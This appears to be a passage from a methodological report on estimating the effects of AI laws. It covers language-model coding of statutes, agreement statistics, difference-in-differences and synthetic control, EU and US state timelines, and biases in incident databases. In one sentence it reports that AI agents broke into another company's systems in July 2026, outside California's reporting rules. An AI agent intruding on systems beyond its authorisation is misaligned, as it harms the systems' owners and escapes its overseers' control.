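Those models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now outdated. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with 1,647 LaborBench questions. Two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, got only 58% and 64% right, while STARA, a research tool designed for statutes, got 83%. STARA gives the model each provision together with the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it.

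The researchers checked 181 provisions that STARA appeared to have reported in error and found that 135 were real provisions the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers made this correction only for STARA, so the 92% is not comparable with the commercial products' scores. They also reviewed only disagreements between STARA and the lawyers, so any mistake that both made still counts as a correct answer.

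Several of the remaining errors could easily recur with AI law. STARA sometimes counted expired rules still printed in state codes, such as a Michigan formula for benefits before October 2000. It mistook another Michigan provision, on sharing information about food stamps, for a power to deduct money from benefits. It also missed rules in state regulations because it searched only statutes. A search of statutes alone in China would miss most of the country's AI rules.

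Newer models can follow a codebook well, at least on simpler texts. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 models with human coders on 150 invented interviews with refugees. Several models matched experienced coders when given structured instructions and a fixed list of categories. But interviews have no amendments or cross-references, so this is weak evidence of how well models do legal research. The strongest models of late 2026 would very likely beat the LaborBench scores, but we can only guess by how much, so index builders should measure accuracy on their own index's questions.

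### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of reliability when most provisions get the same answer. Suppose two coders check 100 provisions and produce these results.

| | Second coder: present | Second coder: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: present | 5 | 5 |
| First coder: absent | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

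**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Each coder says "present" for 10% of the provisions and "absent" for 90%. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "present" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would say "absent" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and:

**κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because the coders agreed on only five of the 15 cases in which at least one of them found a provision. A coder who marked every case "absent" would also agree with either of them 90% of the time, but the kappa would be 0.

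Kappa can be low when one answer is much more common than the other, even if coders rarely disagree. If the same two coders had agreed on 45 provisions as present and 45 as absent, they would still have disagreed on ten, but kappa would be 0.80. Marston and colleagues mention Gwet's AC1 as an alternative for such lopsided data. In the first example, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa. AI law will often produce lopsided data, since many countries lack most of the duties an index covers. Publishing the full table for each indicator lets readers see what the coders disagreed about.

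High agreement between models does not mean their scores are right. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* warns that models trained on much the same text can share a bias. Two models might agree that a country has a strict law because both were trained on the same mistaken commentary.

### What errors do to the estimated effect

Random coding errors make a law's effect look smaller than it is. If a model sometimes scores too high and sometimes too low, for no systematic reason, the scores are more spread out than the laws really are. The same difference in incidents is then spread over a larger difference in scores. In a regression with no controls, the share of the true effect that remains is:

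**var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))**

Here *var* is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error variance is half the true variance, the share is 1 / 1.5, or two thirds. If each extra point really prevented 3 incidents per million, it would appear to prevent 2.

Country fixed effects can make the loss much worse, because they leave only the changes within each country. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1, but only 0.2 of it comes from countries changing their laws. Suppose also that a model scores every country afresh each year, which adds an error variance of 0.5. With fixed effects, the estimate keeps roughly 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, of the true effect. Coders can avoid much of this loss by scoring each version of a law once and keeping the score until the law changes.

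Random error may also help explain why the Data Localization and Restriction Index found no effect in developing countries. If the model coded those countries' laws less accurately, perhaps because of poor translations, a real effect would be harder to detect there.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue that coding errors make their results conservative, which is true only if the errors are unrelated to data-centre openings. When errors are related to the outcome or its causes, the estimate can be too high or too low, or have the wrong sign. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, stress that even 95% accuracy does not protect against this.

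Even a few coding errors can make a law with no effect seem to have one. In an invented example, half of 100 countries require companies to report serious AI incidents. The duty has no effect, and both halves average 20 incidents per million inhabitants. A language model codes 95 countries correctly but records five famous AI hubs as having the duty when they have only proposed it. Those five average 65 incidents per million, and the other 45 countries without the duty average 15. The countries coded as having the duty therefore average 24, against 15 for the rest, so the duty seems to add about nine incidents per million. If the five miscoded countries had had unusually few incidents, the duty would have seemed to prevent incidents.

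Language models are prone to this kind of error because they have read about countries as well as their laws. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025), models scored countries on democracy from general knowledge, and their scores came close to those of human experts. A model asked to score the EU's AI Act could likewise give it a believable score based on the EU's reputation for strictness. A match with existing scores would not prove much, since *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cautions that models may partly be recalling published scores.

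A country's name can also change how a model judges a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models, one of them Chinese, agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" instead of "a person". A model with the same tendency could underrate Chinese rules, though the experiment did not involve scoring laws.

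### Preventing and correcting the errors

One precaution is blind coding, in which the coder sees the legal text without the country's name, its earlier scores or any outcome data. A model may still recognise the country after its name is removed. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, one model could identify both countries in about 45% of cases when only their names were hidden, and in about 10% when capitals, leaders and well-known places were hidden too. Laws would be harder to disguise, because agency names and drafting style can also identify a country. Masking can also remove facts the coder needs, such as which regulator enforces a duty.

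Double coding, in which two coders score the same provision independently, shows where the codebook is unclear. One coder can be a language model, provided the other, a lawyer, scores the provision before seeing the model's answer. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models and people disagree mostly on texts that human coders also disagree on. The lawyer should review the disputed provisions first, then check a random sample of the agreed answers in case both coders made the same mistake.

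The wording of the prompt needs the same scrutiny as the scores. Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices, such as the prompt or the model, could shift results on business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. A researcher could exploit this by trying prompts until the law appeared to work. Researchers can prevent that by fixing the prompt before they look at the outcome data, and they can rerun the analysis with other prompts and models to see whether the result depends on the choice.

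If lawyers check a random subsample by hand, researchers can use it to correct the regression as well as to report accuracy. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that simply replacing the model's scores with the lawyers' scores in the subsample can leave the bias in the rest of the data. Two better methods, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises, are prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both use the subsample to estimate how far the model's errors distort the result. In its simplest form, the correction is:

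**corrected b = b(model, all) + b(lawyers, subsample) − b(model, subsample)**

Suppose the model's scores give an effect of −2.0 across all the data. In the subsample, the model's scores give −2.1 and the lawyers' scores give −3.1. The lawyers' estimate is 1.0 lower, so the corrected estimate for all the data is −2.0 − 1.0 = −3.0. The correction works only if the subsample is large enough to estimate both effects reasonably well. It suits large collections, such as ten years of AI laws from all the American states. For eight national regimes, having lawyers check every score would be simpler.

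The last safeguard is to publish the evidence for each score. For a language model, this includes the model's version, the prompt and any change a person made. Schwab and colleagues publish their lists of documents, institutions and definitions online and share individual provisions on request. The Digital Economic Security Lab at Aalto University publishes its classifications of data-transfer laws with notes on how it made them. Without the source that STARA cited for each answer, Afane and colleagues could not have discovered that the government's lawyers had missed 135 provisions.

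## Isolating the effect of a national AI regime

Researchers cannot observe the EU in 2026 without its AI Act, so they have to estimate what would have happened there using data from other places and earlier years. They usually do this with difference-in-differences, two-way fixed effects or synthetic control.

### Comparing changes

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a law with the change over the same period in places that did not. In the earlier invented example, incidents rose from 40 to 50 in country A, which had a new AI law, and from 10 to 30 in country B, which had none. The estimated effect of the law is:

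**(50 − 40) − (30 − 10) = −10**

Comparing country A with its own past removes the effect of A's permanent features, as a country fixed effect does. Subtracting the change in country B removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally that year, such as a popular new chatbot.

The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the law, A's incidents would have risen by 20, as B's did, to reach 60. Nobody can check this directly, because the law did pass. Researchers usually look at whether incidents changed by similar amounts in both countries in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this doesn't prove that it holds for the year of the law.

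The assumption looks doubtful here because B's incidents tripled. If A's would also have tripled without the law, they would have reached 120, and the law prevented 70 incidents instead of 10. It is reasonable to expect an equal rise in either numbers or percentages, but the two conflict whenever countries start from different levels. Researchers can limit the problem by picking comparison countries with similar starting levels, and by deciding whether to compare numbers or percentages before they see the results.

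With more countries and years, researchers usually run a regression with two-way fixed effects, which adds a constant for each year to the constant for each country:

**outcome = country constant + year constant + b × law score + error**

In the example, the country constants are 40 for A and 10 for B, and the year constants are 0 and 20. Without the law, the equation predicts 40 + 20 = 60 incidents for A in the second year. The actual figure is 50, so the law accounts for a difference of −10 incidents. If the law score is 0 or 1, *b* is −10. If the law moved A from 2 to 7 on a leximetric index, *b* is −2 per point.

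This regression also requires parallel trends, and it assumes that a one-point increase in the index has the same effect in every country and every year. A graded index makes this assumption of equal effects harder to believe. The economists Brantly Callaway, Andrew Goodman-Bacon and Pedro Sant'Anna have shown that comparing a country that moved five points with one that moved two can mislead unless both would have responded alike to the same change. Their responses might differ if, for example, governments adopt strict laws mainly where they expect them to work.

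### Building a comparison country

When no single country resembles the one that passed the law, researchers can use the synthetic control method, which compares that country with a weighted mix of others. They choose the weights so that the mix matches the country's record before the law.

| Incidents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 20 | 24 | 30 | 29 |
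| Country X | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Country Y | 32 | 36 | 48 | 56 |
| 75% X and 25% Y | 20 | 24 | 30 | 35 |

The mix matches the country exactly in all three years before the law. In year 4 the mix has 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 56 = 35 incidents and the country has 29, so the estimated effect is −6. Difference-in-differences between years 3 and 4 gives −5 with X as the comparison and −9 with Y.

The method assumes that the mix would have kept matching the country if the law had not passed. A match over three years could easily be luck, especially if the researcher could choose from dozens of countries. In the best-known application, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller matched California to a mix of other states over almost two decades of data before estimating the effect of its 1988 tobacco-control programme, but few AI outcomes have been measured for that long.

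Synthetic control also fails for extreme cases. The weights on the comparison countries cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so their weighted average can never exceed the highest value among them. For example, no weighted average of other countries could match private AI investment in the United States.

To judge whether an effect of −6 could be chance, researchers run placebo tests. They repeat the calculation for each comparison country as if it had passed the law, and count how many of the resulting gaps are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of all countries, including the one that legislated, with a gap that large. With 11 comparison countries, it cannot be lower than 1/12, or 0.083, even if the law prevented every incident. Researchers conventionally want a value of 0.05 or less, which requires at least 19 comparison countries.

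### Twenty-seven countries with one law

The EU's 27 members count as nearly one case, because the same AI Act applies to them on the same dates. Any other event that affected the whole EU at the time would look like an effect of the Act in all of them. If shared events explained all the changes in their outcomes, a regression that treated the members as independent would understate its margin of error by a factor of about five, the square root of 27.

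The member states do differ in enforcement. Each had to designate its own authorities and adopt its own penalties by August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Some were late, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the AI Act this summer, cites their delays as one reason compliance had been harder than expected. A researcher could estimate what enforcement adds to the Act by comparing states that had a working authority early with states that had one late, though the early states probably also have more capable governments in general.

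### Effects abroad

A law can also change behaviour in the comparison countries. If an EU rule cuts incidents by 20 at home and by 15 abroad, because companies change their products worldwide, the estimated effect is only 5. Spillover can also inflate the estimate. If companies instead launch risky products elsewhere and incidents abroad rise by 10, the same law appears to prevent 30.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the global influence of EU rules the Brussels effect. She argues that companies follow EU rules everywhere when the European market is too valuable to leave, the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and a separate version for Europe would cost more than a single global one. In a 2022 report on the proposed AI Act, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of it to spread this way, particularly through large American technology companies whose products the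 Act would class as high-risk. The law firm Cooley points out that the Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, which makes this spread more likely.

Foreign governments may also copy EU law. A leximetric index records this as a higher score for the country that copied the law, but it cannot record product changes that companies make in countries whose laws stayed the same.

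A legal duty probably has less effect on what a company does in other countries when the company can easily comply in one market alone. A developer can show a notice only to European users, but when it assesses a model's risks, it does the work once for all markets. Researchers can reduce this spillover problem by studying duties that companies can follow locally, or by using comparison companies that do not sell in the regulated market. They can also study the spillover itself by recording which changes a company makes worldwide.

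American state laws may spread in the same way. OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed a bill on the most powerful AI models, and the framework was designed to align with that bill and with laws in California and New York, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If the laws caused OpenAI to adopt the framework, a comparison between California and Texas would miss the effect, because the company would follow the same framework in both states.

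### Laws that follow incidents

Incidents and the news coverage they attract can lead to laws. The 2026 revision of the AI Act began as a simplification, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) connects the ban to growing concern about such images. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over explicit images made with its Grok AI feature.

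Suppose a country usually has 20 AI incidents a month. A scandal drives the number to 60, parliament passes a ban, and the number returns to 20 as the scandal fades. A before-and-after comparison would make the ban appear to prevent 40 incidents a month even if it did nothing. Difference-in-differences would give the same wrong result if the comparison country had no scandal.

A better comparison is with places that had the same scandal but passed no law. Researchers can also test whether earlier incidents predict new laws, as the Cambridge team tested whether growing stock markets had led to shareholder laws. The law's effect is also easier to isolate if its timing depended on something unrelated to the harm, such as a legislature that meets only every other year.

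### Regulation that comes with subsidies

Governments often adopt AI rules and fund AI at the same time. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, also set up a consortium to create a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Singapore committed S$1 billion to AI over five years while relying on voluntary governance frameworks. If AI investment then grew in either place, the cause could be the government's spending rather than its rules, much as colonial history could explain results that economists credited to legal families.

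Scoring regulation and subsidies separately helps only if some places adopted one without the other. If every country with strict rules also spent heavily, no regression could separate their effects. Researchers can sometimes still distinguish them by looking at whom each policy targets. SB 53 puts its safety duties on developers of very large models, while its computing cluster is meant for research and testing. If those developers began to publish more about their safety work, the duties would be a more likely cause than the cluster.

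### Choosing the start date

An estimate also depends on which date the researcher treats as the start of the law, and the AI Act has many possible start dates. This is its timetable after the 2026 revision.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts it |
| 1 August 2024 | It enters into force, but its main duties do not apply yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
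| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply, and enforcement of the rules already in effect starts |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply to AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses in areas such as education and law enforcement (originally August 2026) |
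| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

Companies may act well before a duty applies. Suppose a country has 50 incidents a year, then 42 in the year companies prepare for a new duty and 40 in the year it applies, while a comparison country stays at 50. A researcher who dates the law from when the duty applies, and compares that year with the year before, finds an effect of −2. The effect is −10 if the baseline is the year before companies began preparing.

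An event study can show whether a gap opened before the duty applied, because it estimates a separate effect for each year before and after the chosen date. Such a gap may mean that companies were preparing for the duty, or that the two countries' trends were not parallel to begin with. Company records that show when compliance work began would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The revision makes it hard to tell when companies' expectations changed. The Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems in November 2025, but the change entered into force only on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. By then, some companies had probably finished preparing, while others had put it off because they expected the delay.

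The effects of the high-risk duties will also appear slowly. Under the revised Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies therefore have a reason to launch products just before the duties begin. If they do, launches will jump in late 2027 and drop in early 2028, and a study comparing only those months would exaggerate the damage to innovation. Comparing several years on each side of the date would avoid this.

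### A fixed rule and changing technology

The set of AI systems a law covers can change while its text stays the same. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of more than 200 by 2030. A coder would give an unchanged SB 53 the same score in 2026 and 2030, although it would cover many more models in 2030.

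Year constants remove the effect of technological change only if it affects every place equally. If companies in regulated countries adopt AI agents faster than companies elsewhere, the extra incidents will look like a failure of the law. To guard against this, researchers can compare incidents per user for the same version of a product in two places during the same months.

### When places legislate at different times

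Two-way fixed effects can give a badly wrong answer when places adopt a law in different years and its effect grows over time. Goodman-Bacon explained why in a 2021 article. A small example with two invented states shows the problem. Without any law, each state would have had 50 incidents every year.

| Incidents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state, law from year 2 | 50 | 46 | 34 |
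| Late state, law from year 3 | 50 | 50 | 46 |

The early state's law prevents 4 incidents in its first year and 16 in its second, as companies learn to comply. The late state's law also prevents 4 in its first year. The average effect is therefore −8, but a regression with two-way fixed effects gives +2, as if the laws had caused incidents.

The regression result is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, the early state's incidents fell by 4 and the late state's did not change, which gives −4. Between years 2 and 3, the late state's incidents fell by 4 and the early state's fell by 12, which gives +8. The +8 is misleading because the early state serves as the comparison while its own law is still taking effect.

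Newer estimators, such as those of Callaway and Sant'Anna and of Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham, avoid such comparisons. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method estimates the effect separately for each group of adopters in each year, comparing them only with places without the law, and then averages the results. If a third state had no law and stayed at 50 incidents, this method would estimate effects of −4 and −16 for the early state and −4 for the late one, an average of −8. The method needs some places that have not yet legislated, and it does not correct for spillover or reverse causation.

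### American states as a test

US states are the most promising places to apply these estimators because they pass AI laws at different times. The table shows four prominent laws as of early December 2026. The dates come from the accounting firm KPMG and two law firm publications, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

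| State law | Subject | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Most powerful models | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Most powerful models | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Most powerful models | July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about consumers | May 2026 | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it |

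State laws on powerful models are poorly suited to comparing states. They apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a leading company has to comply wherever it is based. The New York and Illinois laws will also take effect on the same day.

Colorado's law looks like a better test, because an employer or lender could follow it for decisions about people in Colorado and nowhere else. Researchers could compare how companies in Colorado and in similar states inform rejected applicants, before and after January 2027. They should start the "before" period early, because some companies may have prepared for duties that no longer exist. Colorado passed a stricter AI act in 2024, moved its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it before it took effect, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

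Such a study could show what notice and consumer rights do in one state, but not the effect of a national regime. It would probably overstate a national regime's effect on investment, because a company can move to a neighbouring state much more easily than it can leave the country. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A fall in investment after a state passed an AI law might therefore also partly reflect lost funding.

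The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that none of the main attempts so far was a statute. If Congress canceled the state laws, researchers could run the comparison in reverse, because states with AI laws would lose them on a single day while the law in other states stayed the same. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal for a temporary override, which could have created a second change when it expired.

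The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has since moved in another direction. Under a version co-sponsor Lori Trahan outlined in November, the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The rules would then change most in states with weak laws or none, and the strict states would become the comparison group. In either case, any new federal duties would take effect at the same time, so the study would measure the effect of switching from one set of rules to another.

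### Companies near a threshold

Many AI laws apply only to companies above a certain size, so researchers can compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, a method economists call regression discontinuity. A developer with revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, so if only the larger one has a duty, a difference in their behaviour is likely to come from the law. In California and Illinois, the heaviest duties fall on developers of covered models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure.

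There are currently too few developers for this to work. In October 2025, WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* noted that few companies had publicly disclosed training a model above 10²⁶ operations. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring still counted a handful of such models. Hardly any of their developers can have revenue close to $500 million. A company could also avoid the law by stopping a training run just short of the compute threshold.

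Legislators may also have had particular companies in mind when they chose the thresholds. California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill. New York had planned to cover developers that spent more than $100 million a year on computing, but switched to California's revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. If companies lobbied to stay below the threshold, companies above and below it may differ in more than size.

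The EU's threshold for extra duties on models that pose "systemic risks" is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so more models are near or above it. But EU regulators can also designate smaller models, as the think tank CSIS observes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, so some models below the threshold have the same duties as those above it. Researchers also often have to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI looks for large models from lesser-known developers partly by checking which ones score well on benchmarks, and such an estimate could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

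Some models are trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, where the EU's extra duties apply but the state laws do not. Comparing them with larger models is unlikely to isolate what the state laws add, because the same few companies make models of both sizes and probably use similar safety procedures for all of them. If there were more developers near either threshold, comparing models on both sides of it could show how a duty affects companies of about that size, but not how it affects the largest companies or startups.

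### Duties that start at different times

The AI Act's staggered dates allow comparisons between groups inside the EU that face the same general economic conditions. From December 2027 to August 2028, duties for high-risk AI will apply in areas such as education but not yet in medical devices. Researchers could compare how testing changes in the two groups over those eight months. The comparison would probably understate the duties' full effect, because device makers will already be preparing for them. The groups also differ in other ways, since medical devices have long had their own safety rules.

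Regulation 2026/1744 attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Neither has much to do with how many incidents were occurring, so reverse causation is less of a worry for a study of incidents. It remains a worry for a study of investment, because Fudan University also attributes the revision to fears about Europe's competitiveness.

From 2 August 2026, providers of new generative AI systems had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. This four-month window for a shorter comparison has just ended, but anyone who saved output from both groups during it could check how much more often the new systems marked theirs. The difference would understate the rule's effect if companies added marks to old and new systems at the same time, and overstate it if newer systems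 would have marked their output anyway.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models offer a way to study the effect of enforcement. Providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A change in behaviour after that date might be due to the new powers, since the duties stayed the same. But every provider came under those powers on the same day, which leaves no comparison group, and most of the relevant providers had already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

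### Companies with more and less at stake

Comparing companies by how much of their business depends on the EU seems the most practical design for studying the AI Act. It uses many companies instead of a few countries, and if a company changes its product worldwide, the change counts as part of the effect.

In a hypothetical example, one group of companies makes 60% of its sales in the EU and another makes 10%. Before the Act, 40% of the companies in each group test their AI systems for bias. Afterwards, 70% of the group with more EU sales and 55% of the other group do. The difference-in-differences estimate is (70 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 15 percentage points. Because the groups' shares of sales in the EU differ by 50 points, the effect of going from no EU sales to only EU sales would be twice as large, or 30 points, but only if the effect rises in proportion to that share.

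The estimate leaves out anything the Act did to both groups equally. If the Act led large customers to demand bias tests from all their suppliers, part of the 15-point rise in the less exposed group would also be an effect of the Act. The estimate is therefore the difference between the Act's effects on the two groups, which may be smaller than its total effect.

Companies can also change their exposure, and those that most dislike the rules may leave Europe. The remaining companies would then look more willing to comply than the original group was. Measuring exposure before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 would avoid this bias, but many of today's AI companies did not exist then, so the study would miss the Act's effect on them.

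## Incident counts as a measure of safety

All these designs need an outcome that researchers can measure the same way before and after a law. For safety, the obvious candidate is the number of AI incidents. Three public databases count them, mostly from news reports. Their totals depend on what journalists cover, what volunteers record and what companies admit, as well as on how often AI causes harm, and a new law can change any of these.

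### Who records incidents, and what qualifies

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which grew out of work Sean McGregor began in 2018, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it qualifies. By about May 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Only 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that most submitters send in only one report and that the most active are current or former editors. If a few of these active submitters stopped, the database would record fewer new incidents even if AI had become no safer.

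The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. A news-monitoring service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked it. It may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so one long-running story can add several incidents to the count. The researchers found 77 matches for 2025 when they searched for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

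The third database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also relies on public submissions and editors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases and removed duplicates and events without harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

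The choice of database can affect an incident count more than any law plausibly could. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

### How events drop out of the count

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database:

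1. **Detection:** the harm happens and someone can notice it.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition.

The losses multiply across the six filters. If 70% of events passed each one, only about 12% (0.7⁶) would reach the database. If one filter then let every event through, the share would rise to about 17%, and the count would grow by more than 40% with no change in harm.

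Some events are recorded much more easily than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can go viral and prompt a company statement within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

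Allmendinger and colleagues likewise warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In a sample of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US financial regulator, the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

These biases can give countries with similar harm very different incident counts. If newspapers cover twice the share of incidents in one country as in another, the first country's count will be twice as high for the same amount of harm. A country fixed effect removes that difference only if each country's share stays constant over time.

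### Why a good law can look bad

The recorded count is the product of two numbers:

**recorded incidents = true incidents × share reported**

Suppose a country has 100 AI incidents a year and 10% of them are publicly reported. It passes a law that makes AI safer and also requires companies to disclose failures. Incidents fall to 80, and the share reported rises to 20%. The recorded count therefore rises from 10 to 16, so the law appears to have increased incidents by 60% when it actually reduced them by 20%. Because the share reported doubled, the law would have had to halve incidents to keep the recorded count level.

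A bad law can look good in the same way. If companies hide failures because they fear lawsuits, the share reported might fall from 10% to 7%. True incidents could rise from 100 to 120 while the reported count fell from 10 to 8.4. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks fear of liability is already a main reason companies don't share incidents, because a frank internal account of a failure could be used against them in court.

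Difference-in-differences does not solve this problem, because the share of incidents that get reported changes only in the country with the law. Researchers would need a separate estimate of that share. One method compares two databases. If one lists 50 incidents, another lists 40, and 20 appear in both, then the second database contains 40% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the true total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. But the calculation assumes that the databases collect incidents independently, and both the AIID and the OECD monitor rely on the news. Incidents that no journalist covers are likely to be missing from both, so the estimate would be too low.

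### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could keep incident counts from depending on journalists. The table compares the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, using accounts by Mengesha and colleagues and by the California news organisation CalMatters (2025).

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California: most powerful models |
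|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| Who receives the report | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | A state summary, starting in 2027 |
| When the duty starts | December 2027 or August 2028, with the other high-risk duties | August 2025 | January 2026 |

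In the EU, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. California's threshold is much higher. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

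A Californian developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. CSIS notes that New York's law allows 72 hours. California exempts the reports from public-records requests. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the state's yearly summary will be anonymised and aggregated. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which companies had incidents.

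Neither the EU nor California appears to have published any incident figures yet. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident reports at scale did not exist. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

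Even complete incident reports would be hard to use in a test of these laws. The data begin when the reporting duty does, so there are no earlier years to compare with, and places without the duty have no matching data. The reports would be more useful for studying later changes, such as a rise in fines, provided the reporting rules stayed the same.

### Incidents per what?

A rising count may also mean only that more people use AI. Researchers can adjust for this by dividing incidents by use, but the result depends on how they measure use. Suppose that over two years a chatbot's users double, its queries rise tenfold and incidents rise fourfold. Incidents per user have doubled, while incidents per query have fallen by 60%.

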